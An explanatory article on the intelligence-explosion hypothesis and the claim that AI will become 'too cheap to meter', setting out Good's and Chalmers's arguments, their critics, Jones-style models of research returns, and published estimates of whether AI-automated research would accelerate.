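# The intelligence explosion and intelligence too cheap to meter

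## What do "intelligence explosion" and "too cheap to meter" mean?

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that once artificial intelligence (AI) can do the work of AI researchers, it would help produce better AI, which would be better still at the research, and this cycle would continue until machines far surpassed people. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. "Intelligence too cheap to meter" is a newer phrase. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses it for the forecast that machine intelligence will become so inexpensive that people use it for everything.

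"Intelligence explosion" is a claim about speed and "too cheap to meter" is a claim about cost, but both depend on how much useful work a given stock of computer chips can do.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses this passage as the starting point for a mathematical study of the subject. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected such machines to design all the later ones. He also predicted that the first would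 more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

Good (1962) had described the same process more concretely three years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Lower cost was therefore part of the idea from the beginning. He used "explosive" to mean only that science would advance far faster than it ever had. He allowed that machine intelligence might have an upper limit, but thought it probably did not. An editorial note at the end of the essay added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress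 on them.

That doubt concerns Good's word "unquestionably". Ord observes that Good assumed each machine could design a better one, but repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more able than itself, that successor manages a gain of 25%, the next 12.5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is more able than its maker, but none ever reaches two and a half times the ability of the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why Good's conclusion may not follow. New ideas may become harder to find as research advances, and self-improvement may stall for lack of something that better AI does not supply, such as chips or data.

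### Three uses of "recursive self-improvement"

Most writers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

In its loosest sense, the phrase covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, as when engineers use computers to design computers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity could qualify. AI does, since Ord lists cases in which researchers used it to find better methods of training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that existing tools would help create better AI systems, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

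Others, such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reserve the phrase for the full automation of AI research. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) describes an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, and compares it to a 3D printer that could print itself a finer print head without any outside technology. In May 2026 he believed this could happen within two years.

A third use concerns the pace of progress, regardless of who does the work. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up, with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. For example, a laboratory with fixed staff and chips might double the efficiency of its software in twelve months. If the next doubling takes ten months and the one after that eight, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If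 they take fifteen and then nineteen months, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

A laboratory with no human researchers could produce either sequence, so full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Acceleration can also happen without full automation if AI's partial help is strong enough. An intelligence explosion that comes entirely from better software running on a fixed stock of chips is called a software intelligence explosion.

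"Intelligence explosion" also has a strict sense, which Cunningham and colleagues define as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally. Researchers who use equations that behave this way generally think the equations describe a period of very rapid growth, and that some limit intervenes before capabilities become infinite.

### Training, inference and tokens

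*Compute* is the processing power of chips, and AI companies use it mainly for training and inference. In *training*, a very large number of chips process a body of data for weeks or months to produce a model, which is a file of numbers. In *inference*, chips run the finished model to answer a question or do a job. In *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Rev's transcript of a March 2026 talk, Altman compared training to the 22 years a person takes to grow up and be educated, and inference to the one second the adult then takes to solve a physics problem. Laboratories also use compute for experiments, to test research ideas before committing to a large training run.

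Companies usually bill for inference by the *token*, a chunk of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. They charge for both the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. A model that reasons at length before it answers can therefore cost more per answer than one with a higher price per token.

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. It rises when researchers find better methods, even if chips get no faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year. Efficiency can also improve in inference, where a more efficient model needs fewer chip-hours to finish a job.

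### What Altman has claimed about cost

In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. He compared this with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which he put at a doubling every eighteen months, or about 1.6-fold a year. As evidence, he noted that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much faster than tenfold a year, but it compares only two models, so it illustrates the claim without measuring the general rate.

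Altman used the slogan itself in *The Gentle Singularity* that June and repeated it in July at a conference on bank regulation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he recalled the old hope of electricity too cheap to meter, which goes back to a 1954 promise about nuclear power. He said society "didn't quite deliver on that", but it now looked as though "we're about to deliver on intelligence too cheap to meter". He also said the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the last five years and looked set to do so in each of the next five.

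Ten years at that rate would make a unit of intelligence ten billion times cheaper. In the example he gave the bankers, the price falls much more slowly. A software application that cost $100,000 to write in 2020 might cost ten cents in 2030, a millionfold fall, or about fourfold a year. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the $100,000 is presumably a bill for human programmers.) In the same example, the price of an emergency parcel delivery rises from $100 to $1,000, because robots will take longer to develop. The promise covers work that someone can do at a computer.

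At the asset manager BlackRock's infrastructure summit in March 2026, Altman described a future in which OpenAI sells intelligence much as utilities sell water or power, and customers pay for it "on a meter". In the same talk, he repeated that intelligence should become too cheap to meter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* remarked that the slogan does not sound quite the same for intelligence as for energy, and comes closer to "you get what you pay for".

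Taken literally, Altman's two statements contradict each other. A service is too cheap to meter when each customer's use is not worth measuring, so the seller charges a flat fee or nothing, whereas a metered utility charges for every unit, however little. The statements are consistent only if "too cheap to meter" means "very cheap per unit", and most of what Altman says supports that weaker reading. He told the summit that OpenAI wanted to "flood the market" because, if compute is scarce, the price gets very high and AI goes to rich people. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected the cost of intelligence to fall close to that of electricity, which utilities still sell by the kilowatt-hour.

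Customers have become more aware of metered pricing, as Morales (2026) reported in June in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*. In October Altman discussed billing in an interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published as Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), which includes a chapter headed "Token pricing is fake". According to a Chinese-language account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机* (2026), OpenAI had planned to replace token billing with a single price for each task in its next generation of models, but customers objected strongly. They preferred to pay by the token, even if that cost them more, because they distrusted a price when they could not see how it was set. Metered billing may therefore continue even after it is no longer necessary.

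### Why a falling cost can mean a growing workforce

Cost is what a provider spends to complete a task, and price is what the customer pays. The two can differ a lot. 赵颖 (Zhao Ying), in *AI成本从"无人在意"到"巨大问题"* (2026), reports that for most of the AI boom, model companies sold their services below running cost to win market share, and that OpenAI spent about $1.35 for every dollar it took in. When chips are scarce, prices can instead rise well above cost.

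Only one kind of price fall increases the amount of work AI can do. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour to run. Each chip takes an hour to do a task that would take a skilled person an hour, so together the chips do the work of 1,000 people. The company charges $3 a task. That price could halve for three different reasons.

| What changes | Chip-hours per task | Cost per task | Price per task | Tasks per hour on 1,000 chips |
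|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | $2 | $3 | 1,000 |
| Better software halves the compute needed | 0.5 | $1 | $1.50 | 2,000 |
| Chips become half as expensive to run | 1 | $1 | $1.50 | 1,000 |
| The company sells at a loss | 1 | $2 | $1.50 | 1,000 |

Customers see the same price cut in each case, but only better software turns the 1,000 chips into the equivalent of 2,000 workers. Selling at a loss adds no capacity. Cheaper chips can have a similar effect to better software, but only if the company spends the savings on more chips, which somebody has to manufacture.

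Ord writes *L* = *CA*, where *L* is the amount of AI labour, *C* the compute used and *A* the efficiency of the software. With *C* fixed, doubling *A* doubles *L* and halves the compute cost of each task. If the 1,000 chips are doing AI research, the extra 1,000 workers can look for the next efficiency improvement. This feedback loop drives a software intelligence explosion. Cost also determines when AI can take over the research. Cunningham and colleagues count AI research as automatable only when AI can match human researchers' improvements at equal cost.

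In this example, the number of workers grows while their ability stays the same. Ord therefore calls this a "labour explosion" and says that the models built on it leave out intelligence itself. If a system cannot prove a certain theorem, twice as many copies of it may still fail to do so. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, because the AI workers could also spend some of their effort making the next system more intelligent.

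Either claim could also be true without the other. Prices could fall for years without an intelligence explosion if human researchers keep finding savings and rival companies keep undercutting one another. And a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion could keep most of its chips for its own research, leaving so little capacity to sell that its customers pay more than before.

### Today's ability and the best ability

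Altman's tenfold yearly fall applies to the fixed-ability price, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given standard of performance. The frontier price, the cost of running the most capable models of the day on a task, need not fall with it. Altman gave an example of each at the March summit. Getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper in the roughly sixteen months between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4. He also expected models to "someday" spend billions of dollars on a single problem if it was valuable enough. By October OpenAI had moved some way in that direction with its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which used about $10 million of compute according to 虎嗅网.

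A rule in *Three Observations* would explain the divergence. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in ability multiplies the resources required by the same factor. Suppose each step takes ten times the resources, and costs fall tenfold a year. A buyer with a constant budget then gains one step a year, but gaining two steps a year requires spending ten times as much each year as the year before, even though the price of any given ability is falling as fast as Altman said.

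## When would AI that improves AI speed up progress instead of slowing down?

Whether AI that improves AI speeds up progress depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI can do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers also tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more research than the last. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but the second effect could prevent it.

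Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows down. If the three doublings instead take two papers, three papers and four and a half, they last two months, one and a half months and a little over one month, so progress speeds up. If that pattern continued forever, efficiency would pass every finite level within eight months.

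Improvements get harder to find in both cases. But the workforce doubles each time, so progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

### The standard model of research

Economists describe this balance with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that many theories of the time wrongly predicted faster growth whenever the research effort became larger. The history of industrialised countries did not bear this out. His revised model has the following form, in the notation Ord uses:

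dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

*A* is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

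The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find. If β is 1, a team that raises efficiency by 100% in its first year raises it by 50% in its second and 33% in its third. With a fixed staff, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that β is usually found to be above zero in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Growth can then stay steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising, which is why Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth.

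The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, *r*. For growth to stay steady, *L*^λ has to grow at the same rate as *A*^β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times each time research effort doubles. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, *r* is 2, and efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research effort doubles.

### Replacing human researchers with AI

When people do the research, a rise in *A* does not directly raise *L*, since better software does not produce more software engineers. When AI does all the research, labour is compute times efficiency (*L* = *CA*), so it rises with *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives:

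dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

Efficiency now affects its own growth in two opposite ways. Higher efficiency means more AI labour, which contributes the λ in the last exponent, but also that the easy ideas have already been found, which contributes the −β. With compute fixed, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is greater than 1. If λ and β are equal, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows down but never stops.

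Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles, but the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, so the growth rate rises by about 40%. If β is 1.25 instead, the next doubling takes 2.4 times as much work, so the growth rate falls by 16%. Machines design better machines in both cases, but Good's conclusion holds only in the first.

Ord traces the substitution to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and the roboticist Hans Moravec around 2000, who both applied it to AI that speeds up the development of computer chips.

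Some papers define *r* differently. In Ord's paper, it is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does, so the threshold is the same, but the other values differ. For example, when λ is 1 and β is 0.2, the returns to research are 5 and Ord's exponent is 1.8.

The threshold also depends on how much extra research a gain in efficiency produces. The simple model, *L* = *CA*, assumes that 10% more efficient software does 10% more research. Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition, in which the product of three numbers must exceed 1: the returns to research (*r*), the percentage rise in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the percentage rise in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. In the simple model the last two multiply to 1, so *r* has to exceed 1. If people still do much of the work and a 10% gain in efficiency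 adds only 5% to total research effort, *r* has to exceed 2. The threshold falls below 1 if better algorithms also make AI a more talented researcher, so that the same gain raises effort by more than 10%.

### How long each doubling takes

In the simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. When λ is 1, this factor is 2^(1/r − 1). In every case in the table, the first doubling takes twelve months.

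| r | β | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 19% longer | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | 24.6 years | Never finish |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Never finish |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 11% shorter | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 29% shorter | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2, 3.0 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

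When *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and even infinitely many doublings take a finite time. At an *r* of 1.2, all of them together take about 9 times as long as the first, and at an *r* of 2, about 3.4 times as long. Efficiency then follows a hyperbola, growing without limit as it approaches a fixed date.

Early progress looks similar for values of *r* on either side of the threshold. The second doubling takes less than four months longer at an *r* of 0.8 than at 1.2, a gap that an observer with rough data could easily miss. The tenth doubling takes almost five years at 0.8 but only about four months at 1.2. This matters because estimates of *r* for AI software are uncertain, and Forethought's best guess for a fixed stock of chips spans both sides of 1.

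Duplicated effort makes progress speed up or slow down less sharply, but only *r* determines which of the two happens. If λ is 0.5 and *r* is still 2, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last instead of 29%, and the whole series lasts 6.3 years.

### Fast progress is not the same as accelerating progress

Whether progress accelerates does not depend on the amount of compute. Having twice as many chips shortens every doubling by the same factor but does not change λ or β. A laboratory with enormous resources can therefore make very fast progress even while that progress is slowing down.

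Forethought gives an example with an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes only a month, because a huge AI workforce has just taken over the research. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, yet the software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. A laboratory with an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling of twelve months would only double its efficiency in that year, and would need nearly seven years to catch up. The first case could easily be more disruptive for governments and rival companies than the second.

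Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold differently. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI into AI research by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, the epidemiological term for the number of people each infected person infects. When this number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. In the simple model, the feedback strength is λ and the rate is β, so Burtsev's number equals *r*.

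He concludes that the speed of progress doesn't show whether a self-amplifying loop exists. Heavy spending can produce rapid progress without one, and a loop that has only just passed the threshold may at first be too weak to notice. To tell whether there is a loop, researchers need to measure the feedback and the rising difficulty separately, over several generations of AI, rather than rely on how steeply benchmark scores rise.

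### Why the infinity is only in the model

At an *r* of 2, efficiency in the table rises a thousandfold in 3.3 years, and then the infinitely many remaining doublings take less than six weeks. This last stretch is impossible because there must be some limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, and because each round of improvement takes some time, for example to train a new model.

The model's mathematical fault is holding β constant. Forethought expects *r* to fall as software approaches its physical limits and to reach zero at the limit, where more research achieves nothing. Acceleration stops before then, when *r* falls below 1. Burtsev proves a version of this for any model with a finite frontier. If difficulty rises without bound near the frontier while the feedback stays bounded, the reproduction number must eventually drop below 1. A new scientific approach could move the frontier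 further away and restart the process.

World population followed a hyperbola for a very long time, but the curve did not predict where growth would end. According to the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 study Ord describes, population growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. A famous 1960 model extended the curve and predicted an infinite population in 2026, as Thorstad (2024) recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Population is instead on course to level off at around 11 billion by 2100, according to the United Nations projection he cites. This is mainly because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children, which broke the feedback loop long before the planet ran out of room.

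### The philosophical argument for an explosion

Philosophers have debated intelligence itself, which the economic model leaves out. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument as three premises: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and that AI will soon lead to superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. By "soon" he meant within decades. He qualified all three premises with "absent defeaters", meaning unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities.

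Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Making an emulation of a human brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent, but engineers who build AI by machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training to make it more intelligent.

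The third premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

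He named three ways the thesis might fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, as in Ord's series of halving gains. In defence of the thesis, he gave the example of Alan Turing. He thought Turing's design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

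Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. He adds that the argument confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis as a guess, though they do not show that it is false.

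The thesis also leaves out how much time and research it takes to get from each system to its successor. Taking the returns to research into account shows that Chalmers's conclusion doesn't require an explosion. At an *r* of 0.8, the software in the table becomes a thousand times more efficient in about 25 years, even though progress slows down throughout. If that gain were enough to produce superintelligence, it would arrive "within decades", as he predicted.

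Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made more than one argument for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the researchers. Once AI does the work at computer speed, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. In Jones's equation, this sets λ to 1 and β to 0, so ideas never get harder to find. Yudkowsky later abandoned the argument from hardware trends.

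His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is more careful. It frames the central question as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumptions as a curve of returns, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. Economists' current estimates of *r* are one way of doing this. His evidence included human evolution. Natural selection took our ancestors from ape-like to human intelligence with a brain three or four times larger, and without taking longer and longer over each advance. That is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns in brain design. But natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved, so we can't tell from this history how strong the feedback would be.

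### Harder problems

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and the remaining ones don't become easier because an AI is looking for them. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold.

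The standard model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which is what β measures. An explosion requires only that ideas get harder to find more slowly than the AI workforce grows. For example, under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, which is only a little over four doublings. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) puts β for chips at about 0.2, which makes *r* about 5 if there is no duplicated effort. If the workforce had doubled each time the number of transistors did, progress would have accelerated sharply, even though research became eighteen times less productive.

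For the US economy as a whole, Jones finds a β of about 3, so *r* is about one third. Each doubling would then take four times as long as the last, even if the workforce grew in step with technology. When ideas get harder to find, progress can still either speed up or slow down, depending on the value of *r*. That value has to be measured, and it may be different for AI software than for chips or the whole economy.

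Thorstad also argues that even slightly diminishing returns become severe when they compound over many rounds of self-improvement. The growth of the workforce compounds too, and if λ and β stay constant, whichever effect is stronger at the start remains stronger. But λ and β may change, so an *r* above 1 today would support a forecast that progress will speed up, though not a forecast of how long this will last. Thorstad disputes the much larger claim that growth will stay explosive until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He is right that this claim needs far more evidence than an *r* that starts above 1.

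### Bottlenecks and limits

Thorstad points out that if engineers can speed up only the steps that take nine tenths of an algorithm's running time, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster, because the remaining steps take as long as before. He expects something similar in AI self-improvement, where one hard-to-remove obstacle could be enough to slow the whole process.

Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model and call the result a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. As AI cuts the compute for that process to almost nothing, the total approaches half of what it was, then stops falling until AI learns to improve the other process too. Such a bottleneck limits how far progress accelerates but doesn't rule out acceleration, and they consider even a temporary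 acceleration notable. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithm gain most from AI's help, and they expect larger gains where results are easy to check.

Physical limits are harder to quantify. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so they cannot shrink much further. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the limits of what physics allows. Forethought adds that the first AI able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of room to make training more efficient. The last two points are good reasons to expect some room above human level, but they don't establish how much. Neither does *r*, because it measures the returns at today's level of technology.

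### One laboratory or the whole field

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the subject in 2008, doubted that a single project could improve itself faster than the rest of the world improved. He thought progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which firms and researchers borrow from one another, so a project that relied on its own discoveries would soon fall behind. He also thought a capable mind needs a large stock of knowledge more than a few deep insights into design. Yudkowsky replied that fairly small changes in brain design separate people from chimpanzees, and that no amount of accumulated experience would have given chimpanzees the same abilities.

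Burtsev's model suggests another reply. Suppose two equal laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 when they use only their own improvements, so progress at either one would fizzle out on its own. If improvements from the other laboratory add 0.5 to each, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1 and progress accelerates. The sharing that Hanson thought would keep any one project from pulling ahead can therefore push the whole field over the threshold of 1. His objection is strong against the idea of one laboratory leaving the world behind, but it does not count against an explosion spread across many companies. Which is more likely depends partly on how quickly improvements spread between laboratories, which researchers could measure.

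### Whether intelligence is one thing

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued that intelligence does not belong to a brain or a program alone. He argued that a better brain by itself would achieve little, because what people can do depends on their bodies, their surroundings and the knowledge and tools of their civilisation. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet he argued that scientific progress has been roughly linear, while the effort put into it has grown exponentially.

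So far, however, humans have done the research, and a discovery may make them more productive but does not double their number. Jones's equation predicts that such research will need ever more effort to keep up its pace, so Chollet's observation is evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show what happens when *L* equals *CA*. His point about surroundings is harder to dismiss, because AI researchers also depend on things outside themselves, such as data and chips for experiments. A shortage of these would reduce the extra research that each gain in efficiency brings.

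Thorstad raises the related problem that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which Ord explains is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds, and no fact about chess makes either scale the correct one. Algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem because it has a natural unit, the compute needed for a given result. But the feedback loop also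 depends on how much more research a more capable AI gets done, which Cunningham and colleagues regard as the hardest part of their condition to measure.

Chalmers's argument doesn't rely on a single scale of intelligence. It requires only some ability, such as programming skill, that helps a system create other systems with more of the same ability. An explosion in that ability would also increase any other ability closely connected with it. He thought this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

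In their model, Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. For algorithms to improve ever faster, only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research. This could happen in work where a computer can check the answer, including much of programming and mathematics, while a lack of suitable training data held AI back elsewhere. A laboratory could then have an *r* well above 1 and software that improved every month, while its models got no better at work that nobody knows how to grade.

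## How much does AI improve for each doubling of research effort?

If AI took over AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep speeding up only if the returns to research, *r*, were above 1. Nobody has observed such a takeover, so researchers estimate *r* from years in which people did nearly all the work. They compare how fast algorithmic efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew:

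r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Both rates are logarithmic, so they can be measured in doublings per year. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation for AI in which efficiency and effort each triple every year. Each then doubles about 1.6 times a year, so *r* is 1. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year while effort triples, efficiency doubles about 3.3 times a year and *r* is 2.1.

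The table gives *r* for other combinations. The three efficiency growth rates are published estimates for AI. The three effort growth rates cover the recent range of growth in staff and computing power at leading AI companies.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Effort doubles yearly | Effort triples yearly | Effort quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
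| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

### When the ratio is reliable

The ratio equals λ/β only when progress is steady, that is, when growing effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose the true *r* of a field is 1, and effort and efficiency have both grown by 20% a year for a long time. Companies then begin to triple their effort every year. In the first weeks, efficiency still grows at about 20% a year, so dividing the two rates would give an *r* of 0.17. The ratio is too low while progress is accelerating and too high while it is slowing down.

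Staff numbers at the leading AI laboratories have grown rapidly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. More recently, AI has begun to do some of the research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this figure but still assume that research effort triples each year, partly because their figure for efficiency dates from 2024. Their *r* of 1 therefore describes AI research before coding agents did much of it.

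Historical data also rarely separate the effects of duplicated effort (λ) and ideas getting harder to find (β). When effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, a high λ with a high β fits the data about as well as a low λ with a low β. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found this problem in US economic data, where the number of researchers and productivity rose almost in step. The 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Their ratio is much easier to estimate, so historical data can help show whether progress would speed up, but they are a poor guide to how sharply.

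### Estimates for AI and other software

Some of the most detailed data come from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They counted each gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling the program's computing speed would have raised its rating by that much. They fitted a version of the Jones equation that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. Their estimate of *r* is 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12, so if a chess program had improved itself, its progress would probably have slowed down.

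Estimates for computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, are higher. Forethought reports 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put the figure at 1.26, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden put it at 1.2. The three results are close but not independent, since Ho and Whitfill reused Epoch AI's earlier method.

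Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* at 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year on language processing and deep learning. For efficiency, they had only an average growth rate, which they assumed was constant. This is weak evidence for such a favourable result, because the Jones equation has three unknown constants, and Erdil and colleagues show that determining them requires at least four measurements of efficiency. Ho and Whitfill therefore started with a broad range of possible constants and gave more weight to those that fitted the trend, so their starting assumptions still influence the estimate. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025, their estimate fell to about 0.96.

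Tadepalli mainly measures how fast the computing power needed to run a model falls, since this determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. Tadepalli gives half the weight to one estimate of this kind and divides the rest among three estimates based on training. With these weights, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while laboratory staff grows about 2.4-fold, which makes *r* 1.07. Tadepalli also varies each input at random within a plausible range, 200,000 times, and *r* exceeds 1 in 56% of cases. That percentage depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and a software intelligence explosion in the same model also requires a second condition, on the tasks AI can perform, so 56% is not the probability of an explosion.

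| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Forethought | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, counting papers | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, counting staff and compute | Language models | 0.96 | Not given |
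| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | 1 | Not given |
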